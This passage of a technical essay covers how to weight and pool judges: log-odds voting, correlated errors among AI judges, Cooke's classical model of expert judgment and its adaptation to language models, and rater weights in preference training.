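Berend and Kontorovich also show that the chance that the pooled verdict is wrong is at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p_i − ½) × w_i over all judges. A judge with an accuracy of 0.9 adds 0.88 to Φ, about as much as five judges with an accuracy of 0.7 add together.

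### One strong judge and four weaker ones

Suppose a panel has one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone. The log-odds vote is right 91.7% of the time.

The strong judge has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have 0.85 each. If three of the four oppose the strong judge, their combined weight is 2.54, against 3.04 for the strong judge and the fourth. The strong judge is therefore outvoted only when all four oppose it, which happens on about 3% of questions. The four are right in 77% of those cases. Following them corrects the strong judge's answer on 2.4% of all questions and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 0.7%, so accuracy is 1.7 percentage points higher than with the strong judge alone.

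With only two judges, the rule cannot improve on the better one, because that judge has the higher weight and so decides every disagreement. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the algebra.

Suppose the five-judge panel uses the market rule, and each judge gives its chosen answer a probability equal to its own accuracy. After 20 known-answer items, of which the strong judge gets 18 right and each of the others 14, the strong judge has about 300 times the weight of any other judge and 99% of the total. From then on, the pooled verdict is the strong judge's verdict, which is right 90.0% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, the strong judge's share of the weight stays at 39% however long the record grows.

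The reason is that wealth tracks which judge is probably the best forecaster, while a log-odds weight measures how much evidence one vote gives about one question. A longer record only makes the estimate of the log-odds weight more precise. The market rule keeps its regret bound even if the judges copy one another, but the log-odds rule has no such guarantee.

### When judges share their mistakes

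Suppose the four weaker judges are copies of one model and always agree. Their combined weight of 3.39 exceeds the strong judge's 2.20, so their answer wins every time, and the accuracy of the log-odds vote falls from 91.7% to 70%. The majority vote also falls to 70%. An organiser who knew about the copying would count the four as one judge with a weight of 0.85. The strong judge would then always outvote them, and the panel would be right 90% of the time.

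The pooled probabilities are also wrong. When all five judges agree, the rule gives their answer a probability of 99.6%, but the true figure is 95.5%. When the four copies oppose the strong judge, the rule gives the copies' answer 77%, but the true figure is 21%.

In this example, the organiser knows each judge's exact accuracy but has no record of how often the judges are wrong on the same items, and can't get one by scoring them one at a time. Adding more judges won't help either. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example of an election in which voters' information is so closely linked that the better candidate wins with probability p no matter how many people vote.

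Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence, the two premises of most jury theorems, are in fundamental tension. Voters with similar evidence tend to make the same mistake on misleading questions, so their errors aren't independent across a mixed set of questions. Considering one question at a time may restore independence, but most voters are more likely to be wrong than right on a misleading question, so adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely.

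### How often AI judges are wrong together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine AI judges from seven companies, all released in 2024 or 2025. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 items, and the correct answer to each was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the judges always err on the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

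effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. The formula gives 1 for four copies of one model and 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. Adding more judges like these nine can't raise the result above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder for everyone.

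Using different companies' models helped very little. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and a panel with one judge per company was worth only 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Human annotators did better. Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth between four and six independent ones, assuming that they are interchangeable.

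Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was 2.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges choose between two responses and the better one is already known.

Kohli also tried weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy on other items. This raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% in the main test and made no difference on three other datasets, where the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But the experiment is a weak test of log-odds weights. The judges' accuracies in the main test ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy were nearly equal.

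More recent evidence suggests that even different kinds of AI judges may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when they ran at high effort. The labels may explain part of this overlap. If human raters follow a convention that the rubric doesn't mention, every judge that reads the rubric literally will look wrong on the same items.

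### Allowing for shared errors

An organiser can try to estimate how the judges' votes depend on one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives each pair of judges a coupling, a number that measures how strongly the two tend to vote alike. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that correct for the judges' tendency to vote alike.

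If the couplings between judges differ depending on the correct answer, no weighted vote is best, because the amount of agreement is also evidence. In an extreme example, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the correct answer is, so every log-odds weight is zero. But the judges mostly vote together when the correct answer is yes and split more evenly when it is no. In a large panel, the size of the majority then identifies the correct answer almost perfectly, even though each vote alone gives no information.

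Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the approach with six AI judges on three tasks. They estimated the weights and couplings from patterns of agreement, without known answers. The figures are shares of correct verdicts:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | One set of couplings | Separate couplings for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
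| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Weighting alone gained one to three points, and allowing for dependence gained another seven or eight. Kohli had less success with a method that chose weights to reduce correlated error. The method closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel and independent judges on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another dataset. Estimating dependence takes a lot of data, because six judges form 15 pairs and 38 form 703.

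Correlation also affects which judges belong in a panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that the best panel of k judges is the k most accurate ones if their errors are independent. When errors are shared, a less accurate judge may add more than another strong one that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the panel. On medical questions, the paper compares the most accurate models with panels built by repeatedly adding the model whose answers gave the most new information. The best panel built this way had five models and was wrong 16.3% of the time, against 17.0% for the most accurate models. Another method, which penalised similarity without properly accounting for how errors depend on one another, added weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

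Turkmen and colleagues also calculate a limit on how accurate a large panel can be. In their model, each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every judge, and a number ρ measures how much of a judge's performance depends on it. If every judge is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the average they found on the medical questions, even a panel of unlimited size will be wrong 24% of the time.

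### Whether to drop the weak judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against the common practice of keeping only the most accurate judges when the aim is a reliable probability as well as a verdict. An example with two judges shows why this could be right. A judge with an accuracy of 0.7 can't change the verdict of one with an accuracy of 0.9, but it can show when to doubt that verdict. The stronger judge is right 95% of the time when the two agree and 79% of the time when they disagree. Using both judges reduces the expected log loss from 0.325 to 0.295.

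Li proves more generally that if an organiser could calculate the exact probability of each answer given all the votes, an extra judge could never increase the expected log loss or squared error, because the organiser could always ignore the new vote. The proof doesn't assume independence, but the calculation is much harder without it.

The experiments used four benchmarks with known answers:

| Benchmark | Pairs of responses | Judges |
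|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 |

The judges were a mixture of language models and reward models. Li repeatedly split each benchmark at random, using half the items to score the judges and the other half to test the pooled result. A judge with c correct verdicts out of n received a weight of log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). This is the log-odds of a correct verdict, with one success and one failure added to keep it finite. Li compared the whole panel with panels of the top three, five and ten judges.

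Log-odds weights improved the verdicts even before any correction. On JudgeBench they raised accuracy from 70.4% under majority voting to 73.9%, while weights proportional to accuracy reached only 70.7%. On RewardBench they raised accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6%. Keeping only the top five judges raised it further, to 79.3% on JudgeBench and 95.9% on RewardBench.

On JudgeBench, the whole panel's probabilities had a log loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.69 from always giving 50%. The panel was at least 90% confident on 87% of the items but was right on only 78% of those. Adding up the log-odds of dozens of judges who share errors would produce this kind of overconfidence.

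Li then applied *beta calibration*, a formula with three adjustable numbers that converts each pooled probability into a corrected one. The ranking by log loss reversed:

| Benchmark | Whole panel, before | Top five, before | Whole panel, after | Top five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 1.22 | 0.58 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.45 | 0.68 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

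On LLMBar, the calibrated figures were 0.012 for the whole panel and 0.014 for the top five judges. Li's explanation is that disagreement from weak judges shows which items are difficult. The whole panel also beat a smaller one with one judge from each of nine model families, and panels chosen in more elaborate ways at best tied with the whole panel.

Li reports some exceptions. On LLMBar, the top ten judges did very slightly better than the whole panel, which included two judges who were right only 41% and 45% of the time. Another LLMBar judge gave a readable verdict on only 54% of the items. On RewardBench 2, where many of the 174 reward models have similar training, adding four more judges with some missing verdicts made the result slightly worse. Li therefore advises organisers to remove judges whose verdicts are often unreadable. Li also advises removing judges who are reliably worse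 than chance, although the theory implies reversing their votes instead.

The calibrated results have a more serious problem. On JudgeBench, beta calibration raised the whole panel's accuracy from 74% to 99.9% and a simple majority vote's from 70% to 100%. The calibration formula adjusts only the pooled probability, so it can change a verdict only by moving the cut-off between the two answers. If the correct response is equally likely to be first or second, no cut-off should remove nearly every mistake. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the correct answers in the data have the same label, as they would if the data recorded each verdict as "correct" or "incorrect" instead of "first" or "second". The formula could then get almost everything right by always predicting that label, and the calibrated losses would provide very little evidence of what weak judges contribute.

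Li also tried temperature scaling, which divides the pooled log-odds by a single number. It treats both answers alike, so it can't exploit a one-sided label. With this correction, the whole panel's log loss was 0.545 on JudgeBench and 0.229 on RewardBench, while the top three judges scored 0.501 and 0.200 with no correction. By these more trustworthy figures, dropping the weak judges improved the probabilities as well as the verdicts.

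This doesn't contradict Li's theorem, which assumes that the organiser can calculate the exact probability from all the votes. Temperature scaling makes the whole panel less confident, but it can't distinguish agreement among near-copies from agreement among judges with different weaknesses. An organiser who simply adds up log-odds would therefore do better with a few accurate judges than with the whole panel. Keeping the weak judges makes sense if there is enough data to estimate which of them make the same mistakes.

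## Cooke's classical model for scoring and weighting experts

Risk analysts faced the problem of weighting experts long before anyone pooled AI judges. They ask engineers, doctors and volcanologists about quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels, and the answers often differ enormously. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed the *classical model*, which scores each expert on questions with known answers and turns the scores into weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, list its uses since then, including studies of nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the island of Montserrat. The data from dozens of these panels are public, so researchers can check whether the weights helped.

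### What the experts provide

Log-odds votes need judges who choose between answers, whereas Cooke's experts estimate quantities. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% *quantiles*. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The second number is the median, and the first and third are the ends of a 90% interval.

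The experts do this for the real questions and for the known-answer items. In one study of food-borne illness, analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Experts need only give a sensible range for such a figure. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten known-answer items. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend at least 15 if the experts have a full day and there are no more than 35 real questions.

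### Statistical accuracy

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let s_1 to s_4 be the shares that actually fell in each range over N items. The mismatch is

T = 2N × [s_1 ln(s_1/0.05) + s_2 ln(s_2/0.45) + s_3 ln(s_3/0.45) + s_4 ln(s_4/0.05)]

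where an empty range adds nothing. The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler distance again, this time between the observed shares and the ones the expert's quantiles imply.

If the expert's probabilities are right and the items are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is a p-value, the probability under that distribution of a mismatch at least as large as T. A score near zero means that the expert's probabilities are hard to reconcile with the answers.

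With ten items, for example:

| Answers in the four ranges | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

The top score is the highest possible with ten items, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer range. The expert in the bottom row gave 90% intervals that missed six answers, when one miss would be normal.

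The score depends only on which range each answer falls in, so a near miss lowers it as much as a wild one, and a better estimate can even lower it. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same intervals for ten items, except that on four of them one expert's median is exactly right. An answer equal to the median counts as below it, which changes that expert's counts in the four ranges from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 1, 6, 2, 1 and lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square curve fits poorly with only ten items, and they advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above about 0.05. Weights proportional to the score would still give the expert with the less accurate medians about twice as much influence as the other.

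Adding up a log score for each item, as the market rule does, would be simpler. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object to item-by-item scores. Their example is an expert who gives heads a probability of one half on every toss of an unfamiliar coin. The expert's total is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would show that the forecast was badly wrong. Statistical accuracy distinguishes the two cases, so it can reveal that a whole panel is poor. The objection is weaker for relative weights, because if every toss landed heads, a rival who leaned towards heads would gain on this expert each time.

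### Information, the cut-off and the pool

Experts can achieve good statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful, so the classical model also gives each expert an *information score*. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and, if known, the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. Let r_1 to r_4 be the shares of that scale covered by an expert's four ranges. The information score for the question is

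I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r_1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r_2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r_3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r_4)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the known-answer items. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the interval thus roughly doubles the score. But quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

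The weight is the product of the two scores, unless the expert's statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off α:

w = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α

w = 0, otherwise

Statistical accuracy almost always decides which expert gets more weight. The expert with 1, 4, 4, 1 in the table has about 460 times the statistical accuracy of the expert with 3, 2, 2, 3. Hanea and Nane found that the information scores of 322 experts in panels from before 2006 ranged from 0.25 to 3.81. Even if the accurate expert had the lowest of those scores and the inaccurate one had the highest, the accurate expert would get about 30 times the weight. The gap in statistical accuracy is often much wider on real panels. Across the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, the best expert's statistical accuracy was 890,000 times the worst expert's on average (geometric mean).

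In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), Cooke points out that experts can give themselves a high information score just by choosing quantiles close together. He therefore intended information to separate only experts whose statistical accuracy is similar.

The pooled forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions:

F(x) = [w_1 F_1(x) + w_2 F_2(x) + …] / [w_1 + w_2 + …]

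Here F_e(x) is the probability that expert e gives to values up to x, with the probability in each range usually spread evenly across it. Averaging the quantiles is easier but gives bad results when experts disagree. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the average quantiles are 5 and 6, a narrow interval that both experts think very unlikely. In the ground-beef example, the average of the 48 medians was 533, but the median of the averaged distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

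The analyst chooses the cut-off, α, by trying each expert's statistical accuracy in turn and scoring the resulting pool as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the α that gives the pool the highest product of statistical accuracy and information. Suppose three experts have equal information scores and statistical accuracies of 0.83, 0.10 and 0.0018. The analyst would compare a pool of all three, with weights of 89%, 11% and 0.2%, a pool of the two most accurate, and the most accurate expert alone.

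Cooke proves that the cut-off also makes the product a proper scoring rule in the long run, though this isn't guaranteed with ten items. He considered searching directly for the weights that give the pool the best score, but found that they generally didn't reflect the individual experts' performance, and he thought this would encourage experts to game the scoring.

Analysts often use a variant with *item weights*, which replaces an expert's average information score with their score on each question. An expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question then loses weight on that question only.

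### Performance on held-out items

Colson and Cooke examined 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 items with known answers. When they scored the pools on the same items that had set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33. The product of statistical accuracy and information was on average 3.4 times as high as with equal weights. In 12 panels, the pool with item weights was identical to the best single expert.

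This is weak evidence, because the cut-off was chosen to maximise the same score used in the comparison. The questions the experts were consulted on would provide a better test, but their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the known-answer items and scored the pools on the rest. With ten items, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45.

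Performance weights now beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this one-sided would be 0.001. The average advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. The performance-weighted pools had only about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones but twice the information, so their whole advantage came from narrower distributions. A user who cares most about statistical accuracy could reasonably prefer equal weights. The test can't measure the loss of accuracy precisely, because a panel with ten items leaves only two for testing.

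Performance weights that did well on the items used to set them didn't always do well on new ones. For a panel on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights scored 0.61 on the original items, compared with 0.36 for equal weights, but they scored less than half as high as equal weights on held-out items. The best predictor of how well performance weights did was the quality of the best expert. In panels where that expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05, performance weights scored on average 1.54 times as high as equal weights, compared with 1.14 times in the other panels.

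### The dispute over leaving out one item

Robert Clemen was the first to ask, in 2008, whether the weights worked on items that hadn't helped to set them. As Colson and Cooke report, he removed one item at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the pool on the missing item. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same test to more panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

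Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one item at a time is biased against them, and Colson and Cooke repeat his example. One expert says that a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, weights proportional to the probability each expert gave to the results are equal, and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert has four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so each missing result gets only 0.32. Over ten tosses, the combined probability that the reweighted pools give to the missing results is about 100 times lower than the original pool's.

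Clemen's method of leaving out one item exaggerates the harm from performance weights that follow chance results, but such weights do some harm on new items too. If the coin in the example is fair and the first nine tosses include five heads, the performance-weighted pool gives heads a probability of 0.68. Its expected log loss on a new toss is 0.76, compared with 0.69 for equal weights. Leaving out one item would have given an estimated loss of 1.14.

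Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's figures. In his supplement, he compares their results for 28 panels with the published ones. He can't identify the panels for six of their results, and many of the others differ from the published figures. For a panel on space debris, Lin and Cheng's score for performance weights was 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25. Cooke says limitations of his own early software might explain part of the discrepancy for one panel, but he can't explain most of the other discrepancies.

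Tests that hold out larger groups of items favour the classical model. Cooke split 13 panels with at least 16 items into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split in 62 panels and found an advantage for performance weights in 45. Colson and Cooke removed overlapping and subdivided panels, combined Eggstaff's results with their own, and counted 54 wins in 73. Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he and Colson used Eggstaff's program, with some errors corrected, and the data are public.

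### Whether experts really differ

Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 known-answer items. Performance weights scored better than equal weights on held-out items in 42 panels. The average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. An expert with perfectly accurate probabilities would average 0.5, so neither figure is a cause for concern.

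The same paper compares single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for full ranges and pooling those. The weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, measured on the same items used to set them. Eggstaff's held-out tests give some support for a real gain, because the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of the predictions.

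Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts on a panel could be equally good, with scores that differ only because of fatigue, distraction or luck with the items. They shuffled the answers to each item among the panel's experts, so an imaginary expert might get the first item's quantiles from one real expert and the second's from another. They repeated this 1,000 times for each panel. If only chance separated the experts, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have an average statistical accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

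Their conclusion that equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting doesn't follow. The shuffling shows that some experts are consistently better than others, but not whether ten or fifteen items can identify them well enough. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 items. When the researchers used different groups of 13 items to set the weights, eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out tests support the general method, not any particular set of weights.

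### Known-answer items that share a cause

The chi-square test assumes that the items are independent, but analysts often choose closely related items. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes a panel in which eight of the 21 items were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. A single unexpected worldwide surge would push all eight answers towards the top of every expert's range, so experts with reasonable uncertainty would look badly wrong eight times.

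Calleo's correction, published in October 2026, replaces N in the formula for T with an *effective number*, an estimate of how many independent items would carry the same information as the actual set. Suppose the ten items in the earlier table were worth five independent ones. The statistical accuracy of the expert with 3, 2, 2, 3 would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057, and that of the expert with 1, 4, 4, 1 from 0.83 to 0.93, so the ratio between them would fall from 460 to 16.

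In simulations with strongly related items, the usual test gave up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts a score below 0.05, though only 5% should score that low. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of items has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than about 15 independent items.

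Calleo also recalculated the scores in 45 published panels. If each panel's items were equivalent to half as many independent items, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 would fall from 75% to 53%, and more than 5% of the total weight would shift between experts in 44% of the panels. Calleo assumed the halving because most published panels don't record how their items were related. For three panels that did, Calleo estimates that 21, 18 and 20 items were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, though these figures depend heavily on how one models the relationship between items.

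The corrected scores were fairer but didn't produce better pools. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 known-answer items and tested the pools on new questions, using a quantile score where lower is better. With strongly related items and no cut-off, the ordinary weights reduced the average loss by 17% to 19% compared with equal weights, and the corrected weights reduced it by 14% to 17%. The ordinary score penalised every expert too much, but the experts it penalised most were usually the worst.

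The cut-off made a much bigger difference. The ordinary weights reduced the loss by 16% to 19% across all the simulations without a cut-off, but with one the result ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. Choosing the cut-off that looked best on 20 items put almost all the weight on one or two experts, much as a long record does under the market rule, so the pool lost the other experts' information. This is a reason to doubt the standard advice to optimise the cut-off, at least with so few items.

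Calleo warns that if all the items share one surprise, a random split puts that surprise in both parts, so the held-out test rewards experts who happened to anticipate it. A stricter test would keep related items in the same part. Colson and Cooke averaged over every possible 80% split, including those that separated related items, so some of their 26 wins may reflect such shared surprises.

### A version for language models

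In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (July 2026), Zheng and Zhang adapted Cooke's idea to language models. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which has four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Each model gave a probability for every option. In each subject, they used 20% of the questions as known-answer items and the other 80% as the test, and they averaged the results over five random splits.

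Their weights don't come from Cooke's product of statistical accuracy and information. For each subject, they take a model's average log score on the known-answer items, S, and calculate

w_i = e^(S_i) / (e^(S_1) + e^(S_2) + …)

The experiment uses no chi-square test, information score or cut-off. Some change was unavoidable, since the usual classical model needs quantiles of a continuous quantity. Cooke proposed a version for separate categories, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more items. The experiment therefore tests weighting by log score, and its results don't show how Cooke's own rule would perform on language models.

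One panel contained three strong models of similar quality: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. A mixed panel added four that were mostly weaker: Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.5 35b, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-OSS-20b. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Three models, MMLU | Three models, MMLU-Pro | Seven models, MMLU | Seven models, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
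| Best single model | 93.8 | 87.8 | 93.6 | 88.0 |
| Majority vote | 94.2 | 87.0 | 92.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal averaging of probabilities | 93.9 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 83.8 |
| One log-score weight per model | 94.2 | 86.9 | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| Accuracy weights for each subject | 94.1 | 86.5 | 92.7 | 85.3 |
| Log-score weights for each subject | 94.0 | 88.0 | 94.3 | 87.8 |

Among the three strong models, weighting made almost no difference on MMLU and scored two points higher than equal averaging on MMLU-Pro. In the mixed panel, it added 2.2 points on MMLU and 4.0 on MMLU-Pro. But the best single model, Claude, scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than the weighted panel of seven. Although that gap is within the variation between splits, an organiser could have matched the panel by using only the model with the best record.

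The weighted panel gave better probabilities than Claude on MMLU-Pro, with a log loss of 0.56 against 0.60, but on MMLU its log loss of 0.33 was worse than Gemini's 0.31. Adding the four extra models to the three strong ones raised the panel's log loss from 0.27 to 0.33 on MMLU and from 0.49 to 0.56 on MMLU-Pro.

The weighting formula helps to explain why. Raising e to the power of an average log score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct answers. For Claude on MMLU-Pro this is about 0.55, and for the weakest model, Qwen 3.5 35b, it is about 0.17. Doing the same for all seven gives Claude 24% of the weight and Qwen 3.5 35b 8%, when equal weights would be 14% each. The four added models together keep about 42%. (These figures use overall results on the test questions. The actual weights vary by subject.)

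A longer record doesn't change this, because an average stabilizes as items accumulate. Under the market rule, which uses the total, Claude's lead over Gemini on MMLU-Pro would give it about 25 times Gemini's weight after 20 items and 11 million times after 100. Under Zheng and Zhang's rule, the ratio stays at about 1.2 to 1. Multiplying the average by a constant can increase the differences between weights. Zheng and Zhang found that moderate constants helped, while very large ones could concentrate the weight too much, and they set the constant to 1 in the main experiments.

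Averaging also reduced confident mistakes, but the weights contributed little to this. In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, the weighted and equal averages were each wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude and 5.0% for a majority vote. However, averaging also made the weighted pool too cautious. On MMLU, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 15.5 percentage points, about twice the majority vote's figure. Most of that difference must be underconfidence, since the pool was right 94% of the time.

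### Unreliable models and weights for each subject

Zheng and Zhang also added artificial bad experts to the panels. Some gave random probabilities, some were confident in a wrong answer, and others always chose the same option. As more were added, majority voting and equal averaging became much less accurate, while the methods that used known-answer items declined more slowly. The formula handles confident errors well, giving a model that typically assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.01 about a fiftieth of Claude's weight.

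These bad experts were bad at everything, so a single weight for each model worked nearly as well as separate weights for each subject. To see when separate weights matter, the researchers combined three real models with five artificial ones. In one test, the artificial models were specialists, accurate in biology, business or economics and unreliable elsewhere. In another, they were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The table again gives percentages of correct answers on MMLU-Pro:

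| Artificial models | Questions | Equal averaging | One log-score weight per model | Log-score weights for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Business | 97.9 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Specialists | All subjects | 92.6 | 89.4 | 94.2 |
| Wrong about economics | Economics | 67.4 | 84.7 | 88.9 |
| Wrong about economics | All subjects | 92.2 | 94.6 | 97.4 |

When the panel included specialists, giving each model a single weight was worse than no weighting, because poor results in other subjects reduced the specialists' influence in the subjects where they were most useful. The artificial models exaggerate the effect. Among the seven real models, separate weights for each subject beat single weights by only 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro.

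Using a separate weight for each subject also means that each weight is based on fewer known-answer items. With five items per subject, the mixed panel answered 85.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly using separate weights and 86.5% using one weight per model. With 50 items per subject, separate weights did better, with 87.4% correct against 86.8%. An organiser with only a few known answers in each subject would therefore do better to pool them and give each model one weight.

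## Weighting human raters in preference training

The multiple-choice tests in the previous section produce a pooled answer that an organiser can mark right or wrong. In preference training, a reward model or language model instead learns from the raters' verdicts, so a developer who wants some raters to count for more has to decide where in training to apply the weights.

### Three places for a rater's weight

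Suppose three raters compare responses A and B. On items with known answers, Rater 1 has been right 90% of the time, and Raters 2 and 3 have each been right 60% of the time. Rater 1 prefers A and the other two prefer B, so a majority vote gives the label B.

The developer can put the weights into the pooled label. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for Rater 1 and 0.41 for each of the others. A is therefore ahead by 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. The developer can train on the label A, or keep the 80% as a *soft label* by using the loss

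−0.8 log P(A preferred to B) − 0.2 log P(B preferred to A)

If the label gives A an 80% probability, the loss is smallest when the reward model does too, which under the Bradley–Terry model means scoring A 1.39 points above the other response. Training on the plain label A would keep raising A's score, however far ahead it already was.

Another option is to keep the three votes as separate training examples and multiply the loss on each by its rater's weight. The total loss is then smallest when the reward model gives A a 73% probability, because Rater 1 holds 73% of the weight. With equal weights, it would be 33%. This also works when each comparison has only one label, as most did for InstructGPT, so there are no votes to pool.

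The weight can also go inside the Bradley–Terry model. In their survey of the statistics of preference training, Liu and colleagues describe a version in which each rater k has a noise parameter β_k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_k (r_A − r_B)))

A rater with a large β nearly always picks the response with the higher score, one with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the response with the lower score. If β is 2.20 for Rater 1 and 0.41 for Raters 2 and 3, Rater 1 is right 90% of the time and the others 60% when the responses are one point apart. The scores that best fit the three votes then put A ahead by 0.61 points. The lead is small because the model assumes that all three raters become more accurate as the gap widens, so Raters 2 and 3 would probably have picked A if it were far better.

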